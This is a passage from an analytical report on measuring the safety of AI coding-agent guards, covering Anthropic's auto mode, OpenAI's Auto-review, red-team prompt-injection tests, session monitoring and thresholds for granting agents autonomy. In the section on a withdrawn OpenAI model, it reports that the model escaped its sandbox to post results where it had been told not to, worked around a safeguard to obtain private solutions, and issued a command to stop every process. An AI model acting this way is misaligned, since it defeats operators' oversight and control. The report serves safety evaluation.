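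The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published totals are enough to calculate every figure in the table.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

When auto mode and the tester disagreed, auto mode was right 800 times and the tester six times. Testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have lowered the share of dangerous commands that ran only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

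Testers also became less careful as a session went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

A difference of this size can't be due to chance, but it may not carry over to real work, because the testers had no code of their own at risk. People did much better in the approval experiment described in the first section, where participants who saw a conventional prompt refused 54 of 120 unsafe requests, or 45%. The guard's 89% is also less certain than a sample of 1,053 suggests, because Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If 20 commands each appeared about 50 times, the result would mostly show how the guard handles those 20. The commands were also clearly dangerous, while most of the misses that Anthropic examined at launch involved judging whether the user had agreed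 to the action.

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, compared with 61% of its plans. It takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them. That is plausible, but a high approval rate alone doesn't show it, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if only one in 1,000 were harmful.

Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 corresponds to deleting rows from a live database. Harm of grade 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

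These users chose their own mode, and their reasons for choosing it may affect the result. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks each step himself when he works on live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions include more of the work that could cause serious harm, and auto mode looks safer than it is. Auto mode sessions can also run longer, which gives the agent more chances to do harm and may bias the result in the other direction.

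The comparison is even harder to interpret because it covers only flagged sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm per session would be equally common in both. Anthropic gives neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions, so outsiders can't calculate a confidence interval. A random sample of the actions that auto mode allowed would avoid the problem, but none of the published studies includes one.

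Vorwerck also reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is working. However, at the false-block rate measured at launch, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block, so Gusto's figure doesn't show how often the blocks were correct.

### Deliberate attacks

Anthropic worked with two outside companies to test auto mode against attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions during a two-week pilot. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the classifier again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

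Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes the attacks that Anthropic had used to make the improvements, so the unseen ones are the better test. On those, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its miss rate on them had also started at 12%, the new rate would be

0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% = 7.8%

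The new misses would have offset almost a third of the gain. An operator who changes a guard should rerun all the old tests, not just the ones that failed.

These numbers come from Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the methods and lessons but gives no miss rates. Neither company reports how many attacks there were. The improvement could easily be due to chance if there were 100 attacks, but almost certainly not if there were 1,000. Anthropic also doesn't report whether the changes made false blocks more common.

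One of Apollo's lessons, like AmPermBench, concerns how much a guard should see. More context helps it judge an action, but adds cost and delay and gives attackers more ways to influence it. Anthropic compromises by having Claude Code supply selected facts. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

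The other company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other content that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned the study but didn't see the scenarios beforehand. Trajectory Labs ran each of the 72 scenarios ten times. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the models Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

If the attempts were independent, 720 attempts without a success would put the upper bound on each model's success rate at 0.4%. But runs of the same scenario tend to end the same way, as do actions in the same session. In the extreme case, where all ten runs of a scenario always have the same outcome, the test has only 72 independent units and the upper bound is 4.1%.

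The result is also weak evidence about the guard itself, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own. Without any permission checks, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the guard had at most two attacks to stop.

The same study tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With full access and no guard, 137 of 720 attacks succeeded (19.03%). With Auto-review, in which a second model reviews proposed actions, 42 succeeded (5.83%), a reduction of about two-thirds. Those 42 could have come from as few as five scenarios, so the rate is less certain than two decimal places suggest. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic notes that it might perform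 differently. Both agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the protections in the companies' own browser extensions.

The attackers had optimised their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models or guards under test. A fixed set of attacks cannot bound the success rate of an attacker who studies a guard and adapts to it. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection.

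### An average user as the standard

The threshold "as safe or safer than an average user" compares the guard with the user it replaces but sets no limit on the amount of harm.

A relative threshold makes sense because few users were reviewing perfectly. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and about half of active command-line users had created rules that let some shell commands run without asking. Keeping manual approval as the default would not have made those people careful. A relative threshold is also easy to test, because the guard and the tester can judge the same planted commands without anyone needing to know how common harmful actions are in live work.

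The weakness of this standard is that the result depends on the people chosen for comparison. A guard that blocked 20% of the dangerous commands would have done better than Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6%, but much worse than the participants in the other experiment, who refused 45%. Because attention drops during long sessions, the standard also gets easier to meet as users tire. And an average hides the careful reviewers, for whom the change might increase the risk.

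The comparison is per action, but total harm also depends on the number of actions. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, and Anthropic found that Team and Enterprise users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. In the tester study, people allowed 7.8 times as many dangerous commands as the guard did, so auto mode would reduce total harm unless agents proposed nearly eight times as many harmful actions. That margin is comfortable for clearly dangerous commands, but nobody has measured it for ambiguous ones like those in AmPermBench, because Ji and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks.

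An absolute limit would require figures that Anthropic has not published. Suppose agents propose 10 million actions a day across all users, and one in 100,000 is harmful. A guard that misses 11% of the harmful actions would allow 11 a day, while people who miss 86% would allow 86. The guard easily passes the relative test, but it would fail a limit of five a day. If agents proposed ten times as many actions, the guard would allow 110 harmful ones a day and still pass the relative test.

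Using the same classifier for every user also makes errors less independent, a risk that average miss rates don't reflect. If the classifier misjudges a certain kind of command, it may do so in every session where that command appears, whereas one user approving a bad command out of tiredness doesn't make other users more likely to do the same.

Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review changes to important live systems, where even a low average miss rate could be too high.

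## OpenAI's Auto-review and a withdrawn long-horizon agent

In April 2026, OpenAI released a similar guard, called Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex. Codex does most of its work inside a sandbox, and a second AI agent approves or denies only the requests to act outside it. In July, OpenAI reported that it had withdrawn a different agent from internal use after several incidents and had since restored limited access.

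### How Auto-review works

By default, Codex runs its agent in a sandbox, a set of technical limits on what a program can reach. The agent can read files, edit those in a specified folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. It has to ask the user before doing anything else, such as fetching a web page or editing a file elsewhere. Auto-review sends these requests to a second agent instead (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). At launch, the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking.

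The sandbox does not change, and actions inside it still run without review. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls with their output, and the exact request, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Because it receives tool output, it has more context than Anthropic's classifier but is more exposed to hostile instructions.

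When the reviewer denies a request, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent must find a materially safer way or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. A user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may deny it again.

### Why the approval rate does not reveal missed harm

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review's effect inside OpenAI with a snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user, whereas manual approval would have interrupted a user for all 720 requests.

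The snapshot is only illustrative, but it fits the reported rates. Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox, and sessions stopped to wait for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval. The agent recovered after more than half of denials.

These figures show that Auto-review is convenient, but they don't measure how many harmful requests it approved. All three cases in the table have 713 approvals and seven denials.

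| Harmful requests among the 720 | Harmful requests denied | False-allow rate | False-block rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 | 7 | 0% | 0% |
| 14 | 7 | 50% | 0% |
| 7 | 0 | 100% | 1.0% |

When harm is rare, the approval rate limits how high the false-block rate can be. The reviewer denied only seven requests, so it wrongly denied at most seven harmless ones, or about 1% of them. The approval rate does not limit the false-allow rate, because any harmful requests the reviewer missed are among the 713 approvals. A reviewer that denied 1% of requests at random would have almost the same approval rate and miss 99% of the harmful ones.

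Only an audit of approved requests would reveal the missed harm. Ruling out a harmful share of 0.1% would require auditing 2,995 approved requests, which corresponds to about 42,000 agent actions at the snapshot's rates. Trębacz and colleagues report no such audit.

The approval rate also depends on where the operator draws the sandbox boundary. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes rules that let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval. If such rules covered 400 of the 713 approved requests, the reviewer would approve 313 of the remaining 320. Its approval rate would fall from 99.0% to 97.8% without any change in its decisions on those 320 requests.

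Trębacz and colleagues calculated the 99.1% figure by comparing Auto-review with users' approvals in a sample of internal sessions from March 2026, so it measures how often Auto-review agreed with users who had approved a request. Since people also approve harmful requests, Auto-review may have been right in some of the cases where it disagreed.

### The dangerous-action tests

OpenAI's internal traffic contains few dangerous requests, so the company tested Auto-review on existing and synthetic examples. It reports recall, the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer catches (100% minus the false-allow rate). It gives no sample sizes, but the rates imply a minimum. For example, a recall of 99.3% requires at least 134 cases if it is a simple proportion, because in a smaller test one miss would give a lower figure and no misses would give 100%. The last two columns show how much the upper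 bound on the false-allow rate depends on the sample size.

| Test | Recall | False-allow rate | Fewest possible cases | Upper bound with that many | Upper bound with 1,000 cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Overeager actions | 90.3% | 9.7% | 31 | 23% | 11% |
| Prompt injection, three kinds of attack | 99.3% | 0.7% | 134 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% | 3.9% | 51 | 12% | 5% |

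The prompt-injection result covers attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering, recall fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say the additional misses were mostly actions the reviewer rated as not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with the rating. If so, some of these cases shouldn't count as misses, but the researchers should have settled which ones before the test, because deciding afterwards makes it too easy to excuse the reviewer's mistakes.

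The 0.7% figure applies only to those attacks. In the outside injection test in the previous section, some attacks succeeded despite Auto-review, though they may never have reached the reviewer.

These rates exclude harm inside the sandbox. Suppose an agent proposes 100 harmful actions, 20 of them inside the sandbox, such as deleting unsaved work in the project folder. All 20 run, and if the reviewer misses 9.7% of the other 80, about eight more run. The false-allow rate for the whole system is then about 28%.

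OpenAI writes that the tests gave it enough confidence to deploy Auto-review internally, but it doesn't say what results would have been too poor to justify this. It also cites growing use by its staff as a reason for confidence in a wider release. Growing use shows that staff prefer fewer interruptions, but they would prefer this whether or not the reviewer caught harmful actions.

### Later changes to the defaults

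OpenAI has been slower than Anthropic to make its guard the default. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, recommends manual approval for most tasks. Desktop app users must enable Auto-review in the settings before they can select it.

Models trained for cybersecurity work are an exception. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an update of 5 August 2026 that confines the agent to the workspace when a user selects one of these models, and requires approval for anything outside it. Auto-review handles the approval requests if it is available, and otherwise the user does. The update also applies the approval rule in company-managed installations, where an earlier version could leave it out.

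This default is stricter than full access but less strict than asking a person every time. The April results don't show how well it works for these models, whose requests may be harmful more often or harder to judge. OpenAI also controls who can use the models. According to the onboarding guide for Daybreak, its access programme for security work, organisations already allowed to use GPT-5.6 Cyber still need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

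Operators can also send some commands to a person instead of the reviewer. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists documentation from November for rules that require fresh approval from a person. These rules are useful for actions so damaging that even a 1% miss rate would be too high.

### Why OpenAI withdrew the long-horizon model

Auto-review evaluates one request at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent for which reviewing single requests was not enough. The agent ran on an internal model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had earlier disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited group of staff access and monitored its use. The model then behaved in ways that OpenAI had not anticipated in its tests.

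In one incident, OpenAI had told the model to post experiment results only to an internal Slack channel, but the model instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which asked for results on GitHub. The sandbox should have prevented this, and earlier models had given up, but this one kept trying for about an hour and got out.

In another, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a safeguard blocked it, the model took a series of steps to get around the block. OpenAI notes that each step could look acceptable on its own. But the model had openly stated its purpose in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, so anyone who read the whole session could have seen what it was doing.

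OpenAI paused access because of "incidents like these". It does not report how many there were, or how many people, sessions or actions the trial involved. It also doesn't mention a threshold set in advance, so it appears to have decided based on how serious the incidents were. That is reasonable for an unforeseen failure, since a single escape from a sandbox shows that the sandbox isn't secure.

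### Counting actions or sessions

A series of individually acceptable actions can do harm even when no guard is involved. Suppose an agent tidying a database copies a table, deletes the original because a copy exists, and later deletes the copy because it looks like a leftover. A reviewer who saw either deletion alone might reasonably approve it, but together they destroy the data.

An audit of such an agent can give very different results depending on whether it counts actions or sessions. Suppose the agent completes 1,000 sessions of 100 actions each and does harm in this way in ten of the sessions.

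| What the auditor does | Harmful | Total | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judges each action on its own | 0 | 100,000 | 0% |
| Counts the action that completed the harm | 10 | 100,000 | 0.01% |
| Judges each session as a whole | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

An auditor who judged each action on its own would find no harm in 100,000 actions and calculate an upper bound of 0.003% on the rate of harmful actions. The calculation would be correct, but one session in 100 would still do harm. Auditing more actions in the same way would lower the bound without revealing the problem. To find it, the auditor has to choose sessions at random and read each one from beginning to end.

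Even when each harmful action is recognisable by itself, longer sessions can make an agent much more dangerous per session without any change in its failure rate per action. If actions fail independently at a rate of 0.01%, a session of 20 actions has a 0.2% chance of at least one failure, and a session of 5,000 has a 39% chance.

These figures may also be too optimistic for long sessions, because they assume that the failure rate stays constant. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as sessions went on. Thousands of short sessions would not reveal this decline. Letting an agent run for a week instead of an hour increases exposure, even if the number of users and the permissions stay the same. Operators should therefore treat the change as a new canary stage.

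Counting sessions has drawbacks too. A session with one wrong payment counts the same as a session with forty, so the operator also needs to record the amount of harm. Long sessions accumulate slowly. If each lasts a week and ten run at a time, the 299 clean sessions needed for a limit of 1% take 30 weeks.

OpenAI was already monitoring whole sessions before the withdrawal. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a system that reads sessions of OpenAI's internal coding agents after they end and sends suspicious ones to people. In five months it covered tens of millions of sessions. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 sessions.

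This is an alert rate, so it excludes anything the monitor missed. As with software canaries, the operator also has to report a new model's results separately, or the average across models will obscure its failures.

The choice of unit also affects a guard's measured performance. In MonitoringBench, Auto-review succeeds if it would reject at least one action in a session. Longer sessions give it more chances to reject something, including by mistake. If it wrongly denied 0.9% of harmless requests, independently of each other, it would reject something in 36% of harmless sessions with 50 requests. To interpret a detection rate per session, readers therefore also need the false-alarm rate per session, which OpenAI doesn't give.

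### What changed before the model returned

OpenAI made four changes before restoring access:

- It turned the incidents into new tests.
- It trained the model further, partly to remember instructions over long sessions.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the agent had done and when the monitor had intervened.

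The new monitor can stop a session while it is running, whereas the earlier system read sessions after they ended. But the user then decides whether to continue, and users often approve harmful actions.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying "a small set" of the environments in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions low in severity. It did not publish the number of environments or any rate.

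A small replay leaves a lot of uncertainty. If it had contained 20 serious actions and the safeguards had caught them all, the upper bound on the miss rate for serious actions would be 14%. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 serious actions, all caught. OpenAI acknowledges that the model doesn't always repeat its behaviour in a replay, because its choices vary and the reconstruction is imperfect. A replay in which nothing goes wrong may therefore be luck, so each environment needs several runs.

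The replay covered only known failures, and OpenAI doesn't report whether it had also used them to develop the safeguards.

In one of the misses, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out and did nothing. OpenAI doesn't explain whether its severity rating reflects what happened or what would have happened if the command had worked. The second is better for estimating future harm, because the next such command may not time out.

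OpenAI restored only limited internal access. In July it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since it began restoring access several weeks earlier. It did not give the number of sessions, so nobody outside the company can calculate an upper bound on the rate of serious circumvention. If there had been 500 sessions, the bound would be 0.6% per session, assuming the monitor and the users noticed every serious case.

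OpenAI had also continued to adjust the monitor, aiming to reduce unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards. It doesn't mention repeating the replay afterwards, so the earlier results may not apply to the adjusted version.

Withdrawing the model did not undo the effects of its actions. OpenAI quickly closed the public GitHub post, but other participants in the benchmark had already read it, and six successive record entries cite it.

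An agent that returns after retraining is a new version, so its count of clean sessions has to restart from zero. The operator should also limit how often a withdrawn agent can try to return. If each re-entry test gives an unacceptable agent a 5% chance of passing, and the developers retest it five times after changes that don't help, it has a 23% chance of passing at least once. To keep the total risk at 5% over five attempts, the operator has to run each test at 99% confidence. If the limit is a 1% rate of failed sessions, that takes 459 clean sessions per test instead of 299.

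## Promotion of one class of action at a time

OpenAI restored access to a whole agent at once. An operator can instead let an agent do one kind of work, such as editing documentation, without approval while a person still approves everything else. The operator then has to decide how much evidence to require before promoting each kind of action.

Some designs promote by class but do not specify how much evidence promotion requires. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes agents that run scientific workflows, requires approval for every workflow submission. It would require evidence of reliability before letting a class such as resubmission after a repair run unattended, but sets no number. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) gives each skill of a business agent one of four levels, so a sales agent may assess new leads alone while its contract negotiation stays in shadow mode. It does not define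 how results should move a skill between levels.

Rohit Taneja and Travis Weber propose numbers in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*. Their company, Pheo, sells the system they describe, and they did not compare it with any competing product.

### From a tolerated failure rate to a run of approvals

The system, called OATS (Open Agent Trust System), checks each command before the agent runs it. Fixed rules, without an AI model, assign the command to one of 33 classes. If several classes fit, the most severe one applies. OATS counts consecutive approvals separately for each combination of class and resource, such as a code repository. Taneja and Weber call each combination a lane. A rejection resets the lane's count to zero. Once the count reaches a threshold, the agent may act in that lane without asking.

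The proposed thresholds come from the zero-failure rule at 95% confidence, applied to the failure rate the operator tolerates.

| Classes | Tolerated failure rate | Approvals in a row |
|---|---:|---:|
| Documentation, tests, reading, issue administration (8 classes) | 10% | 29 |
| Shell commands, boilerplate code, screen interaction (5) | 5% | 59 |
| Business logic, dependencies, merges, typed input (7) | 2% | 149 |
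| Severe actions (13) | none | never |

The 13 severe classes include deploying software, reading credentials, changing access rights and running destructive commands. No number of approvals is enough to promote them, because a clean record doesn't make them reversible.

Ten approvals, the common rule, cannot exclude a failure rate as high as 25.9%. These thresholds require 3 to 15 times as much evidence. Pheo's own product still uses ten approvals for every class that can be promoted. It already excludes the severe classes from promotion, but the separate thresholds are only a proposal.

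A 5% limit is 50 times the 0.1% used in earlier examples, so it suits only classes whose failures are easy to undo. Shell commands may not qualify, because that class also includes every command the rules don't recognise. Taneja and Weber tested the rules on dangerous commands rewritten in eight ways, and on average the rules recognised 52% of them. The rules missed all three cases where one command downloaded a script and another ran it, since neither command is remote execution by itself. If such commands land in the general shell class, an agent promoted there could run them without asking. In a live test, one agent split an installation in a similar way unprompted, although it only read the downloaded file.

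### What resets do to the count

Let *p* be the chance that the reviewer approves an action, and *E*_*N* the average number of reviewed actions it takes to get *N* approvals in a row. The agent first needs a run of *N* − 1 and then one more approval. With probability 1 − *p*, the reviewer rejects that last action and the agent starts again, so

*E*_*N* = *E*_(*N* − 1) + 1 + (1 − *p*) × *E*_*N*

Solving for *E*_*N* gives (*E*_(*N* − 1) + 1)/*p*. Starting from *E*_0 = 0 and adding up the terms gives

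*E*_*N* = (1 − *p*^*N*) / ((1 − *p*) × *p*^*N*)

With *p* = 0.95 and *N* = 59, the result is about 392 reviewed actions. Taneja and Weber present this as the realistic number needed for promotion, along with 202 for the 10% limit and 965 for the 2% limit. In their live test, the agent asked to run an average of 2.7 ordinary shell commands for each skill (a package of instructions) it installed, so reaching 392 commands would take about 143 installations.

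These figures are for an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit. The rule should block such an agent, and a reliable one passes much faster.

| True failure rate | Average reviewed actions before 59 approvals in a row |
|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 61 |
| 1% | 81 |
| 2% | 115 |
| 5% | 392 |
| 10% | about 5,000 |

The more serious problem is that resets let an unreliable agent keep trying. An agent that fails 5% of the time has a 4.8% chance of passing on its first 59 actions, which is the basis for the 95% confidence. The chance that it has passed rises to 19% after 118 reviewed actions and 63% after 392, and it is certain to pass eventually. A threshold of ten is far weaker, since an agent that fails 10% of the time reaches it after an average of 19 reviewed actions.

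One fix is to raise the threshold after each rejection. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Subodh Lonkar gives each successive test a smaller share of the total error allowance, proportional to 1/*j*² for test number *j*, and never restarts the numbering. For a 5% limit, this schedule would require 69 approvals in a row on the first attempt, 96 on the second, 111 on the third and 158 on the tenth. An agent at the limit would then have less than a 5% chance of ever passing.

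The other fix is to keep the whole record, as a Beta-Binomial model does. To exclude a 5% failure rate, the agent then needs 59 reviewed actions with no rejection, 93 with one, 124 with two or 153 with three. A prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely lowers each number by one. Compared with a reset, this method requires fewer actions after a late rejection but more after an early one. An agent rejected once, at its 50th action, needs 93 actions in total instead of 109, but one rejected at its fifth needs 93 instead of 64.

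Keeping the record protects the operator better than resetting it and delays a good agent only slightly. An agent with a failure rate at the 5% limit has about an 11% chance of passing within 153 actions, compared with 27% under the reset rule. An agent with a 1% failure rate needs 87 actions on average instead of 81. The 11% chance of passing is still above 5% because the operator checks the record repeatedly, and a confidence sequence is needed to remove that excess.

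Taneja and Weber prefer resets partly because an auditor can replay the decisions by counting. Replaying decisions made with the thresholds above would hardly be more difficult, since they need only two counts, reviewed actions and rejections. A better argument for resets is that they respond quickly when an agent gets worse, whereas three rejections in a row after 1,000 approvals barely change a complete record. An operator could use the complete record for promotion and a short recent window for demotion.

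A Beta record also needs the right threshold. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol for agent systems, promotes an agent when its estimated reliability, the mean of the Beta distribution, exceeds a value such as 0.98. If all rates are assumed equally likely at first, 49 clean actions are enough. But the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would then still be 5.9%, almost three times the 2% that corresponds to the threshold. The operator should base promotion on this upper bound instead of the mean.

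### Approvals as evidence about unattended work

As the first section noted, a run of approvals bounds the failure rate only for actions taken under review. Taneja and Weber know of no way to bound the failure rate of unattended actions from the approval record alone.

Part of the gap comes from harmful actions that reviewers approve. A run of 59 approvals rules out a rejection rate above 5%, but if reviewers reject only a share *s* of bad actions, the failure rate could be as high as 5% divided by *s*. In the approval experiment described in the first section, participants with a conventional prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests, which would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 11%. For reviewers like Anthropic's paid testers, who refused 13.6%, the limit would be 37%.

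Operators can fix this part with evidence from outside the approval record. A second person can recheck a random sample of approved actions blind, as in the chicken-price lawsuits. Operators can also plant harmful requests to estimate *s*. Manufacturers have long rechecked their inspectors' work. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* (2011), an American industrial standard based on a military one, calls this "checking inspection".

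Blind review can't close the rest of the gap, which comes from the reviewer's influence on the agent. A person who corrects the agent early in a task may improve all its later proposals. ASTM addresses a similar problem by letting the buyer object if goods made under full inspection are not representative of those made later. Only unattended actions can provide the missing evidence about an agent, so a newly promoted class of action should enter a capped stage with continued checks.

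Harold Dodge designed a factory inspection plan with this feature in 1943. As *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) explains, the inspector checks every item until *i* in a row are good, then checks only a random fraction *f*. After a defect, the inspector goes back to checking every item. For an agent with failure rate *e*, the share of actions that a person reviews in the long run is

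*F* = *f* / [*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *e*)^*i*]

Suppose the operator promotes a lane after 59 approvals but still holds one action in ten for approval. If the agent fails 5% of the time, people review 70% of its actions, because it keeps losing its promotion. Unreviewed failures make up *e*(1 − *F*) of all actions, or 1.5%, where *e* is the failure rate and *F* is the share of actions reviewed. With these settings, unreviewed failures never exceed 1.8% of all actions, whatever the agent's failure rate, because a worse agent spends more time under full review.

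The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every failure in the actions they review, and that failures are independent and occur at a constant rate. But an agent's failures often occur in clusters or become more common over time. Derman, Johns and Lieberman derived quality limits for modified versions of Dodge's plan without assuming independence or a constant rate in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, though such results still require competent reviewers.

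### Long periods and many lanes

A limit on the failure rate per action also permits many failures over a long period. At the 5% limit, an agent that runs 1,000 shell commands unattended could cause 50 failures. Taneja and Weber advise operators who have a quarterly failure budget to calculate the threshold from it. If the agent takes *M* actions a quarter and the operator tolerates *B* failures, the threshold is *B*/*M*, and by the rule of three the operator needs about 3*M*/*B* approvals in a row. An operator who tolerates one failure a quarter therefore needs about 3*M* consecutive approvals, which take nine months to collect at that rate.

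Separate lanes also increase the overall chance of a wrong promotion, because each lane has its own 5% chance. If the agent's failure rate were exactly at the limit in 100 lanes and each lane had one attempt, about five would pass, and the chance of at least one passing would be 99.4%. Dividing the 5% error allowance equally among the lanes gives each 0.05%. For a 5% failure limit, each lane then needs 149 approvals instead of 59.

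That increase is practical only in a busy lane. At three merges a week, reaching even the undivided threshold of 149 merges takes about a year. The operator could pool a class across repositories, but the pooled record puts an upper limit only on the average failure rate, not on the rate in any one repository. An agent that always failed in one repository and never in 99 others with the same traffic would have an average failure rate of 1%.

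Taneja and Weber keep lanes separate and conclude that, for rare actions, their calculation is better used to document what operators can't responsibly automate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly allows no transfer of evidence between action classes and requires a permanent minimum of human approval.

### Trust tiers for software releases

*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes promotion through four tiers for agents that help test and release software. The agent first only makes recommendations, then acts with approval, then acts alone within narrow limits, and finally acts freely under continuous audit with a kill switch. The last column gives the highest error rate that is still consistent with a record that just meets each requirement, assuming independent trials.

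| Promotion to | Requirement | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Action with approval | 85% accuracy over 30 decisions | 28% |
| Narrow autonomy | 90% agreement with approvers over 50 actions | 20% |
| Full conditional autonomy | 95% success over 100 deployments | 10% |
| Full conditional autonomy | No policy violation in the same 100 deployments | 3% |

An agent that violated policy in 1% of deployments would still have a 37% chance of meeting the last requirement. At three deployments a day, a 3% violation rate means a violation about every 11 days.

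Under narrow autonomy, an agent might, for example, be allowed to roll back a canary that receives at most 20% of traffic, while under full autonomy it could also promote new versions. A hundred successful deployments under the narrow limits are weak evidence of how well the agent would decide whether to promote a version, which is a good reason to count each class of action separately.

Baqar and colleagues describe an eight-week case study in which the agent never reached the last tier. They call the results "production-like but anonymized/simulated". The table and text give different figures for the share of decisions that people overrode, 12.6% in one and 14.3% in the other. If either rate applied while the agent needed approval, the agent would have missed the 90% agreement required for narrow autonomy. The case study is therefore not evidence that the thresholds work.

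### Changed models and prompts

OATS identifies a lane by action class and resource, but not by agent version. Suppose an agent collects 58 approvals in a row for shell commands, and the operator then switches to a new model. One more approval promotes the new model, although its one clean action can't rule out a failure rate as high as 95%.

Lonkar treats the model, prompts, memory, tools and workflow as one configuration, which developers have to freeze before collecting the evidence for promotion. Any changed version is a new candidate, and developers have to restart its sample from zero, as they would for a retrained agent, because a change such as a new prompt may fix one mistake and introduce another.

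Frequent updates make this difficult. Claude Code's version number rose by 76 in the eleven weeks between the two documentation checks mentioned earlier. A lane with ten shell commands a day needs six days to reach 59, so it would never qualify if every release restarted the count. The operator can stay on one version for longer, decide in advance which changes are too small to matter, or give the old record partial weight through a prior.

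Lonkar proposes sorting changes by risk before testing them, from new wording to new permissions. The risk category would determine the size of the canary and the level of approval, but every version would still need a fresh sample. Because memory is part of the configuration, an agent that writes to its own memory can become a new candidate without a release.

Comparing each version only with the previous one lets small losses add up. If every update is allowed to raise the failure rate by 0.1 percentage points, ten updates could raise it from 0.1% to 1.1%. Lonkar therefore compares new versions with a fixed reference version on the abilities the operator wants to protect. Replacing the reference requires a separate test, which uses up part of the same error allowance.

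Lonkar has not tested the framework on a real agent. He simulated 3,000 series of ten updates, with an automatic evaluator that overrated each update by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Relying on that evaluator let through at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the series. Correcting its scores against a more reliable reference prevented every harmful update. But in a further simulation of 3,000 series, the correction was based on cases where the evaluator was less biased, and harmful updates passed in every series.

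The correction also needs a lot of data. In Lonkar's planning example, the first update needs about 84,600 scored cases for each measure, and the tenth needs about 158,000. These are conservative figures for comparing average scores, so they don't apply directly to a count of approvals. Still, few classes of action would produce that many cases before the next version arrived.

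## Utah's AI prescription renewals

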